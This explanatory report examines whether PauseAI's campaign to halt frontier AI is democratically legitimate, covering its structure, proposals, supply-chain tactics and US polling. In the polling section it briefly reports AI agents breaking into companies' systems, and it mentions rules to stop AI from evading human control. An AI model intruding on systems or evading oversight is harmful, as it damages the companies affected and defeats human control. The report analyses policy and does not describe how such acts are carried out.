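# PauseAI's argument that its campaign for an AI pause is democratically legitimate

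## What PauseAI is, what it demands and how it defends its standing

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its members fear that such systems could cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its future, a danger known as existential risk. The halt would bind companies, researchers and citizens in every country, and none of them elected PauseAI. Critics therefore ask what entitles a small group of activists to seek it. The movement answers that it only tries to persuade, that polls show majorities on its side, and that it is the AI companies that are forcing a risk on the public without its consent.

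### From one founder to a federation

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the group's *About Us*. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Seven people took part, he recalled in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Should we pause AI development* (2024). He had earlier co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in public decisions, so he was interested in who gets a say before he founded PauseAI. PauseAI became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024. About two years after its founding, it counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and a rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

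PauseAI's leadership changed in December 2025. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years before building up the French chapter, is now chief executive of PauseAI Global, the central organisation, and Meindertsma chairs its board. Da Rui and Fournes give the fullest account of the new structure in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 funding appeal. They describe a federation of more than fifteen national groups that all adopt the same core values, mission statement, public positions and code of conduct. Each group may add to these but not contradict them, and uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke.

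These rules are meant to stop the movement, as it grows, from drifting into general hostility to AI. They also prevent a national chapter from voting to adopt a different demand. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders give advice through a council, but da Rui and Fournes describe no election of the leadership by the members. They concede that purely top-down organising has "no grassroots legitimacy", and they offer local autonomy as the remedy. Local autonomy may keep volunteers content, but it does little to show that the movement speaks for anybody outside it, so any such claim has to rest on other evidence.

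PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and directs, is a separate charity that raises its own money. PauseAI lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes call the American group a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. It campaigns for a global treaty and for federal and state rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the same risks, Elmore describes the aim as a pause until "representative oversight" is in place and developers can proceed safely. This is close to PauseAI Global's wording, but Elmore's statements are not binding on the federation.

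### Which systems would stop, and who would stop them

PauseAI has rewritten its proposal more than once. In October 2024 it called for a treaty, to be signed by every UN member state, that would stop the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of the previous year (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later it asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems" and no longer demanded that every member state sign (PauseAI, 2025).

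The February 2025 text covers a general-purpose model if it meets any one of three tests:

- It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs.
- Its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of academic subjects.

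Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

The exam threshold was out of date when PauseAI published it, because leading models had already passed 86% in 2023. Read literally, the rule would now cover new systems no stronger than those people already use every day. PauseAI's *FAQ* describes a narrower ban on "more powerful" general systems, which would leave almost all existing AI legal. The difference matters for legitimacy because a broader rule binds more people and needs more justification.

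An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce the pause. It would approve new models for release after safety testing and license training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the ban's trillion-parameter threshold, so a developer could need a licence for a model the ban does not cover. To catch violations, inspectors would track AI chips, visit data centres, monitor energy use and encourage whistleblowers.

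PauseAI expects that training will eventually become so cheap that consumer hardware might be enough to train a dangerous model. It therefore wants governments to consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improving computer chips. These limits would affect academic researchers and ordinary computer buyers as well as a handful of companies.

PauseAI regards normal treaty-making as too slow and too easy to block. For its proposed treaty, it wants a new process that includes the United States and China, has "buy-in from all countries" and cannot be vetoed by any one of them. The last two aims conflict, because treaties ordinarily bind only the states that accept them. Removing the veto lets willing countries go ahead but does not by itself bind a country that refuses, and the proposal does not say what would.

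PauseAI's *Theory of Change* proposes a second route to a pause alongside the treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop, so it proposes to lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. Such a pause would need no treaty. A single company, or a single government pressuring it, could impose a pause on the world, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for democratic control. PauseAI has not settled on one account of who should decide. Da Rui and Fournes write that the movement asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", but the February 2025 proposal also urges individual countries, and California in particular, to pause at once.

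The proposal is also imprecise about when the pause would end. The pause would last until developers know how to build the systems safely and the systems are under democratic control. Asked about the safety condition in 2024, Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he did not know exactly how to define a provably safe system and was not convinced that anyone could build one. He called his own proposal "a bit vague" on this point and said that politicians and democratic societies would decide when to "press play". PauseAI accepts that the problem of making AI systems safe may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train them and the pause it calls "temporary" would be permanent.

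Meindertsma defends this vagueness by arguing that a pause is reversible and the creation of superhuman AI is not. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the criteria are unfinished, but a weaker one to somebody who would miss out on, say, a medical treatment during a thirty-year pause.

### What "democratic control" means

In the proposals of 2024 and 2025, the one definite element of the phrase is that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, would be too powerful for "a single company or country" to control. This rules out a monopoly but does not specify who should hold the power instead. Two companies acting together, or two dictatorships, would technically satisfy it.

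By April 2026 the proposal had become more specific. PauseAI (2026) would give signatory countries additional veto powers, so that "a sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe. The coalition could also object to details, including "the instructions given to a system or the values instilled in it". Safety and democratic control would thus be separate requirements.

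The veto's effect depends on how one counts a "sufficiently large" coalition. If each country has one vote, a bloc of small states with a tiny share of the world's population could stop a deployment that most people wanted. If votes follow population, India and China together would hold about a third of them. Either way, the veto belongs to governments, and citizens would have a say only so far as their governments answer to them. A coalition could block a deployment, but nothing in the clause lets a coalition of equal size end the pause. People who share Meindertsma's view of irreversible steps will find that asymmetry reasonable, while those who expect great benefits from AI will see a minority of states holding up everyone else.

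Elmore addresses the problem of undemocratic members more openly in an essay on "Pause World", or life after a treaty. If a body like the United Nations oversaw the treaty, Elmore writes, its democratic members would supply the democratic element and deal with the "less-than-democratic powers" through diplomacy. Elmore thinks even a treaty between the United States and China alone would improve the representation of the world's people and form a base for extending the pause. Elmore ends by hoping for governance "accountable to us, the people".

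A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that also wants to prevent superintelligence, shows what the two-power version might look like. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an executive council would set policy, approve inspections and appoint the head of a technical body. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and would act only by unanimity. The two countries hold roughly a fifth of the world's population. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so only American voters, at most about 4% of humanity, could vote out a government on the council. Each government could also block any decision, a power that PauseAI does not want any single country to have in the treaty negotiations.

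Elmore's claim is plausible as a comparison, because two governments that must agree, one of them elected, represent more people than the managers of a few companies do. But that is a low standard, and "accountable to us, the people" implies much more accountability than a US–China council could deliver.

A treaty among democracies alone would avoid the difficulty, but Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an engineered pathogen or an AI out of control would threaten people whatever their form of government, and that a system that leaves out much of the world will struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy. "Democratic" can mean that rulers answer to voters, or that everyone affected by a decision has some part in it. Admitting China would make the treaty more democratic in the second sense but less so in the first. PauseAI plainly needs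 China in the treaty, so it can realistically offer only control shared among many states, some of them democratic.

### Three questions about legitimacy, and one argument

The dispute over PauseAI's standing conflates three questions: whether a group like this may campaign for a pause, whether the public agrees with it, and whether a pause adopted by governments would rightfully bind the people who object.

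The answers can differ. A group may campaign to abolish income tax even if nearly everyone disagrees, because the right to speak and organise does not depend on being popular. Even broad agreement among Americans would not show that a ban rightfully binds a researcher in Nairobi who had no part in that majority. A treaty that elected parliaments ratified after open debate might bind people rightfully even though the campaign for it began with seven protesters in Brussels.

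The word "mandate" tends to blur these distinctions. It normally means authority that voters have given. Da Rui and Fournes list a "public mandate" among the conditions for a pause, but they mean support so visible that leaders gain by signing a treaty. They also say that politicians do not yet face an organised body of voters, one they can see and count, that cares about existential risk. By their own account, then, the movement still has to build this mandate.

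PauseAI makes its case in scattered places and often for other purposes. It cites public support, for instance, partly to show that a pause is feasible. Put together as a defence of its standing, the argument runs:

1. PauseAI pursues a pause only by persuading the public and those with the power to act.
2. Majorities of the public want AI development slowed.
3. AI companies impose a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
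4. A group acts legitimately if it uses only persuasion to seek a policy that has majority support and would protect people from a grave risk imposed without their consent.
5. Therefore PauseAI acts legitimately in seeking a pause.

PauseAI states most of premise 1 outright. Its FAQ says the aim is to "convince our governments", and da Rui and Fournes treat nonviolence as a hard principle. PauseAI does not itself say "only", but adding the word is fair. Premise 2 is explicit. The *Theory of Change* says that "by far most people" already want AI slowed, and the proposal cites 64% to 69% support for a pause among Americans. Premise 3 is explicit too. Da Rui and Fournes write of a race that goes on "without the world's consent", and Meindertsma objected in 2024 to a small group deciding the fate of humanity while everyone else has no say.

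This report adds premise 4 because the first three do not establish legitimacy without it. Premise 4 is also stronger than the conclusion needs. If persuasion alone is enough to make a campaign permissible, premise 1 is sufficient, and PauseAI would be entitled to march even if every poll went against it. Majority support and the lack of consent matter more for the claim that a pause would rightfully bind those who object. That claim also requires that whoever imposed the pause had the authority to do so. The requirement of democratic control does not establish that authority, since it governs how a superintelligence is built and used after the pause and does not specify who may impose the pause.

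## May an unelected minority campaign to halt AI?

The first objection to PauseAI's standing is that a few thousand activists, whom nobody elected, want a rule that would bind eight billion people. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that "tens of thousands" more signed up within days in September 2026, but even 100,000 supporters would be only one person in 80,000. These supporters are also self-selected and don't represent humanity as a whole. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledged in mid-2026 that the movement had no organised presence in Asia, where more than half the world's people live. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to discover has no say in PauseAI's decisions. A politician who hears constantly from frightened people, and never from those who are content, may also assume that most of the public is frightened.

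### The right to campaign

James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that a free country cannot suppress factions without destroying liberty, and that a minority faction is less dangerous than a majority one because the majority can vote it down. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *On Democracy* (1998), listed free expression and independent associations, alongside elected officials, among the institutions that a large democracy needs. On this view, any minority may petition, assemble and lobby, because elected bodies still make the decisions. Majority support for a new policy also usually starts with a few people whom most others think are wrong.

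The UK Parliament's petition rules separate campaigning from lawmaking. A petition such as Bailey's *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* gets a government reply at 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers it for debate at 100,000, but no number of signatures can make it law.

This answer leaves the worry that a minority that cares intensely may get its way over a majority that hardly cares, since legislators often give way to whoever cares most. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl asked what should happen in such cases and doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem. But the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to lose. AI companies already have that advantage, and asking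 PauseAI to stay quiet until it wins an election would let them influence legislators with less opposition.

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s is a good test because it sought to halt a technology and succeeded for some years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to do so. The EU adopted such rules and resumed approvals in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade law. Activists had pushed for the halt, but elected governments imposed it, ended it and had to defend it before the panel.

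The case roughly fits the theory, but it also shows how little the theory guarantees. The activists' right to campaign did not make them correct about the dangers of GM food, and their campaign affected people who had no vote in Europe. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia rejected GM maize offered as aid, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe. A pause on AI would have far larger effects of this kind.

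### What PauseAI has done with the right

PauseAI describes the Brussels protest of 23 May 2023 as its first public action, but its older list of past events includes a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office from 19 to 22 May and another at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. PauseAI's (2023) announcement of the London protest gives the same dates, so London came four days before Brussels. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, turned up to the group's first protest in London. In *Rag-tag group*, Volpicelli (2023) counted five protesters in Brussels, while Meindertsma remembers seven.

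In May 2024, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. A PauseAI press release (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. That figure overstates the movement's own strength, because PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the present harms of AI, and the two turned out in about equal numbers. "We do not agree on everything," Fournes told the crowd, as quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The march of about 1,000 people on 21 November 2026 is better evidence of growth. PauseAI UK organised this march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause and an international treaty, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

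The movement's lobbying has reached more powerful people than its marches have. In August 2025 the UK chapter published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixty UK policymakers signed it. Da Rui and Fournes note that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to that model before release, but did so with Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced the company, but does not establish that it did. The policymakers did not endorse a pause by signing, only a request that the company keep its word, which is much easier to support.

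In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, one of the parliament's 720 members. Eight members attended. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected signatures from 152 professors for a statement calling for "red lines" in AI development.

The figures for ordinary supporters are vaguer. A campaign around the AI summit in India in early 2026 involved twelve chapters and produced "thousands" of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and "thousands" of petition signatures. For its Brussels demonstration that month, PauseAI also invited people to join "thousands" who had signed a statement for a global pause. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that a later French campaign produced more than 1,000 emails. They admit that the movement could not track participation until it adopted its own emailing tool,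 Activoice. Without exact totals, nobody can tell whether the petition would have reached even the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply in Britain. Signatures spread over fourteen countries also put little pressure on any one government.

### How legislators responded

Legislators have listened to PauseAI's case but have not so far enacted a pause. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development beyond certain capability thresholds. That would be a step towards what PauseAI wants, but it was one member's suggestion. British MPs held a debate on AI safety in December 2025 that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise.

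On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, the closest any British legislator has come to PauseAI's aim. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it and to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused to support the bill. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass. Lawmakers in the United States have a bill with the same purpose, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

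PauseAI cannot claim much credit for Sobel's bill. ControlAI, a separate campaign group that mainly briefs politicians, published the lawmakers' letter. Still, the episode partly answers the worry about an unelected minority, because campaigners proposed a ban to an elected parliament, dozens of its members agreed, and the government was free to refuse.

### The constituency theory and the "public mandate"

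Da Rui and Fournes think politicians who agree with them do little because voters don't press them to act. They imagine an expert briefing an MEP about catastrophic risk. She is convinced but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and her voters never write to her about the issue. If many of those voters spent six months showing that they would remember it at the next election, she could risk acting on the same briefing. Da Rui and Fournes encountered a real example in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position but asked for more public support.

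In this theory, experts supply the argument and the constituency gives politicians a reason to act on it. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress leaders by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They argue that it hardly matters if supporters' letters are clumsy, because politicians weigh the number of letters and the effort behind them. But Activoice lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute, which takes so little effort that a politician who knows this has good reason to discount the email.

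The theory is also less general than the story of the MEP implies. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They think AI differs because companies and states have such strong incentives to keep developing it. That is plausible, so public pressure may be necessary for AI even if it was unnecessary in other cases.

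So far this explains only how to win, but da Rui and Fournes also write that PauseAI can provide a "public mandate". Suppose 5,000 emails reach the MEP. She learns that 5,000 people care enough to press a button, but nothing about the rest of her voters, since PauseAI has no reason to collect messages from people who disagree. She may not even learn what the senders want. One of PauseAI's 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", used worries about employment to draw people into a conversation about extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Some of them may want a pause anyway, but others might be satisfied with better protection for workers.

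A sceptic can add that the procedure is circular, because PauseAI persuades people to want a pause and then cites their support as a reason for one. The usual reply is that all politics shapes opinion. Parties spend months persuading voters, and the votes of the people they persuade still count. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the popular will is mostly a product of the political process and seldom drives it. The political theorist Lisa Disch is more hopeful, arguing in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) that representatives always help to form the groups they speak for, so the process should be judged by how well it brings out objections from the people represented.

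The reply succeeds against the charge of circularity, because an opinion someone got from a leaflet is still their own. The charge is also partly wrong on the facts, since PauseAI's largest surge of support followed news that it had no part in. AI agents had broken into companies' systems, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported.

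Having a constituency does not give the campaign a mandate, however. In an election, everyone may vote, including people the campaign failed to persuade or never reached, and the other side gets to make its case first. Neither is true of a stack of emails, which also does badly on Disch's test because it contains no objections. The emails are good evidence that some voters care a great deal, which is a good reason for a parliament to take up the question.

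### Stopping AI through its suppliers

The defence of minority campaigning depends on an elected body deciding whether to grant what the campaign asks for. PauseAI's plan to lobby chip suppliers for a "unilateral supply-chain pause" could bypass that decision. Such a pause is conceivable because so few companies control the supply. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, TSMC makes about 90% of modern AI chips and Samsung is the only other manufacturer able to produce them, although China's SMIC is catching up. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

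PauseAI tried this approach in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025, when about 25 people called on ASML and the Dutch government to cut off companies developing superintelligence. PauseAI's published demand was that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements, accept checks by an independent regulatory commission and require the same of their own business customers. PauseAI argues that this would not harm medical research or climate modelling. It also points out that ASML already withholds machines from China and Russia on security grounds and can shut machines down remotely.

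Making the same demand of both recipients obscures an important difference between them. The Dutch government can make such a condition law, and its ministers answer to a parliament. Companies can challenge the law in court, and the next government can repeal it. The decision would be democratic for the Dutch, who number about 18 million, or roughly 0.2% of humanity, but imposed on everyone else. But the same is true of every export control, including those the Netherlands already applies.

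ASML's managers answer to shareholders. If protesters persuaded them to stop selling, voters would have had no say in the decision and could not reverse it. In the GM campaign, pressure from activists and customers also led British supermarkets to begin removing GM ingredients from their own brands in 1998 and 1999, but a shopper who disagreed could go to another shop. A chipmaker refused by ASML has no other supplier, so the company's choice of customers would work like a worldwide regulation.

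PauseAI could reply that ASML cannot avoid deciding, because each machine it sells also helps determine how fast AI advances, and nobody votes on those sales either. If neither selling nor stopping has public consent, it seems odd to object only to stopping, which is the choice that can be undone later. This is a good argument that ASML would be allowed to stop and that activists may ask it to, but it does not give the resulting halt any democratic authority.

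The movement could leave the decision to pause with governments by asking suppliers to support public rules and asking governments to make them. Some of its campaigning already takes this approach. The February 2026 march called on the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly, as a step towards binding international regulation. PauseAI's (2023) press release for the Brussels protest argued that governments must impose the pause because companies would not risk their competitive position by stopping voluntarily. A shutdown by ASML alone would need a government's approval soon afterwards to be defensible on the same grounds.

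### Money, control and nonviolence

Outsiders can reasonably ask who controls a movement that wants to influence their governments. PauseAI lists Meindertsma, Otto Barten and Michiel van den Ingh as members of its global board. Under the board, a small paid executive team has replaced a leadership group of around twenty people. The central organisation can already revoke a chapter's licence to use the name, and da Rui and Fournes want it to have the power to withdraw web domains and social media channels as well. Important press requests go to the central communications director.

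PauseAI's funding is modest. Da Rui and Fournes put the total since 2023 at less than $600,000, and wrote that the organisation needed $300,000 a year to survive after October 2026. They want to hire a fundraiser so that it is never again "one grant away from closing". Such dependence weakens accountability, since a donor who can close an organisation by leaving can influence it without giving instructions. PauseAI raises money from donations, grants and merchandise, and does not pay its board members from those funds. Its first financial year as a foundation ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, with the annual report due within six months, so supporters had to wait more than two years for the first report. Publishing a full list of large donors would reduce suspicion more than any statement of values.

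PauseAI has a right to campaign even though its volunteers do not elect its leaders. Members of many charities and churches do not elect theirs either, and a volunteer who dislikes the leadership can leave. But the lack of elections matters when PauseAI claims to provide a public mandate, because even its own volunteers cannot vote on what it demands.

The rule against violence matters more for legitimacy because it limits the campaign to persuasion. The anti-GM movement did not always keep to persuasion; in 1999, Greenpeace activists destroyed a field of GM maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. PauseAI seeks police authorisation for demonstrations and has a code of conduct for protesters. Da Rui and Fournes promise to dissociate publicly from anyone who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with them. Their reasons are partly strategic, as they expect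 that an association with violence would destroy the movement's legitimacy, and this self-interest probably makes the rule easier to enforce.

### Could someone else take over the support?

A campaign can respect all these limits and still do harm if more skilful political actors redirect its support. The United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, but the historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways came to use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Leading AI companies could similarly set up a joint safety body, win it a place in the treaty and secure an exemption for their own "safety research". They could then carry on while everyone else had to stop, and cite a public movement's demand for a pause as their justification.

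Da Rui and Fournes list capture among the ways their movement could fail. To guard against it, they rely on a single clear demand, approved messages, and the charter and licence that bind each chapter. They also argue that public concern is rising anyway, and that without an organised outlet it would be expressed in more diffuse or hostile ways. This is a fair point against critics who would prefer no movement at all, because the public would still be involved in the dispute without PauseAI.

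PauseAI's safeguards protect the organisation better than they protect its public support. On 5 December 2026, two weeks after PauseAI's largest march, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street, as Mills reported. They demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres, and no licence held by PauseAI could have stopped them from appealing to the same public. The charter also leaves a risk within PauseAI, because anyone who gained control of the central organisation could discipline every chapter.

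An exemption for the leading companies would most likely enter a treaty during drafting, which PauseAI mostly leaves to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. PauseAI could best guard against such an exemption by publishing in advance which exemptions would make it oppose a treaty, so that its supporters could recognise a false pause and campaign against it.

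## Do polls show that a majority wants a pause?

A poll with a representative sample includes people who have never heard of PauseAI, so it is better evidence than a stack of emails for PauseAI's claim that the public agrees with it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and most say they would support a pause when a pollster describes one. But when pollsters in June 2026 offered voters a choice between a pause and mandatory safety rules, only about a fifth chose the pause.

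### Where PauseAI's figures come from

PauseAI's proposal puts American support for a pause at 64% to 69%. The higher figure matches a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. YouGov described the letter in its question, telling respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a worldwide pause on certain large-scale AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Support was 69%, with 13% opposed and 18% unsure.

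The source of the 64% figure is harder to identify. PauseAI was already citing it in October 2024, so it cannot come from the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, which produced the same percentage on a different question. PauseAI still cited the 64% to 69% range in April 2026, when YouGov's poll was three years old. YouGov's respondents approved a pause that would have ended in the autumn of 2023, whereas the pause PauseAI wants has no fixed end.

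The claim on PauseAI's strategy page that "by far most people" want AI slowed is easier to support. PauseAI's list of polls includes a 2023 YouGov survey in which 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, an American polling and advocacy group, released that survey at its launch. The group's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI* describes its role as to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. That goal does not make the survey's answers false, but the group did choose the questions.

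### How much the wording matters

In its question about the letter, YouGov explained who wanted a pause and why, but did not mention that anybody disagreed. Support was between 58% and 61% in YouGov's other wordings, and 58% in the plainest of these, which left out the letter.

On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran a poll designed to replicate YouGov's with more neutral wording. It surveyed 2,444 adults and estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

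The 51% in support are barely a majority of the public, and the sampling error is about two points either way. Support rises to 67% if only the people who took a side are counted (51% for and 25% against). Referendums work this way, leaving out people who don't vote, but PauseAI's claim is about the whole public. The neutral option doesn't explain all of the drop from YouGov's 69%, because opposition also nearly doubled, from 13% to 25%.

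PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, an older version of its list, included the Rethink Priorities result, rounded to 50% for and 25% against. PauseAI's current list of polls on regulation omits that result. PauseAI may have just been tidying the list, which still includes a poll in which only 49% of Americans backed a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, with 20% against.

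People are easiest to sway when they have not thought much about a question. When the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. Opinions about AI in 2023 were also somewhat loosely held. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, found 69% support for a six-month pause that year. But *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that only 49% said AI development was too fast when they could also answer that the pace was fine or that they were uncertain. If both figures are right, about a fifth of Americans supported a pause without saying that AI development was too fast.

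### "Slower" is not "stop"

Americans have since become more worried. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 60% in the Sentience Institute's 2023 figures. The two organisations used different samples and wordings, so the exact rise is uncertain.

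In an Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May 2026, 71% said AI was developing "too fast" and 27% were content with the pace (YouGov, 2026). In the newest of these polls, which the research centre AP-NORC conducted among 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said "too fast". AP-NORC drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel, so the result is more reliable than one from volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave that answer.

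This is solid evidence that most Americans want AI slowed, but people who want it slowed may not want it stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported a poll in September 2026, said in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey came closer to PauseAI's demand. In it, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. According to the full analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must therefore have supported both. Those answers are consistent if they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some may have understood both options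 simply as ways of being careful.

In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). The bill would both ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

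This is the best single result for PauseAI because it concerns an actual bill, so opponents of a pause can't dismiss it as a vague wish for caution. But voters could not accept one measure and reject the other. The bill's pause is also much milder than PauseAI's, since it would end once a regulator had working rules, whether or not anyone knew how to make such systems safe.

### Pause or safety rules?

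Most of these polls asked people to accept or reject a single idea. Legislators usually choose between several, and in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to do the same. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of the three options:

- "Ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than those that exist, until research proves that they would be safe.
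- "Regulatory guardrails" would require developers of advanced AI to take safety and security measures, including measures to stop AI from evading human control.
- "No regulation" would leave users responsible for illegal activity and put no new rules on developers.

The first option is a pause, despite its label. It doesn't include a treaty or make democratic control a condition, but it is otherwise closer to PauseAI's demand than anything YouGov asked about in 2023. Voters saw the options in pairs.

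| Pair | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a pause | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A pause or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Guardrails beat each rival option one against one, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. The pause came second, losing to guardrails by 64% to 26% among Democrats and by 69% to 18% among Republicans. The word "ban" may have put some people off, and the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels, but neither seems likely to explain a 45-point gap. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a wish to prohibit it.

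PauseAI has a good reply from the same poll, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The guardrails option offers this control, but PauseAI's central argument is that nobody yet knows how to provide it. A regulator who enforced the option literally would have to stop companies from building the strongest systems, which would amount to a pause.

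This reply shows that voters share PauseAI's goal, but they may disagree about the means. Those who chose guardrails probably thought guardrails would work. Many might support a pause if they stopped believing that, but a movement can't count people as supporters today just because it expects them to change their minds.

Support also weakens when poll questions involve other countries, which matters because PauseAI wants a treaty. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters favoured coordinating with other countries on AI, while 49% preferred that the United States act alone. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. The AI Policy Institute found more support, 55% to 26%, when it asked about shared safety standards and gave arguments on both sides.

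China is the main difficulty. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. After respondents considered the prospect of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted American policy to favour the fastest possible development rose 14 points to 33%, still a minority.

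### Why people want AI slowed, and how much they care

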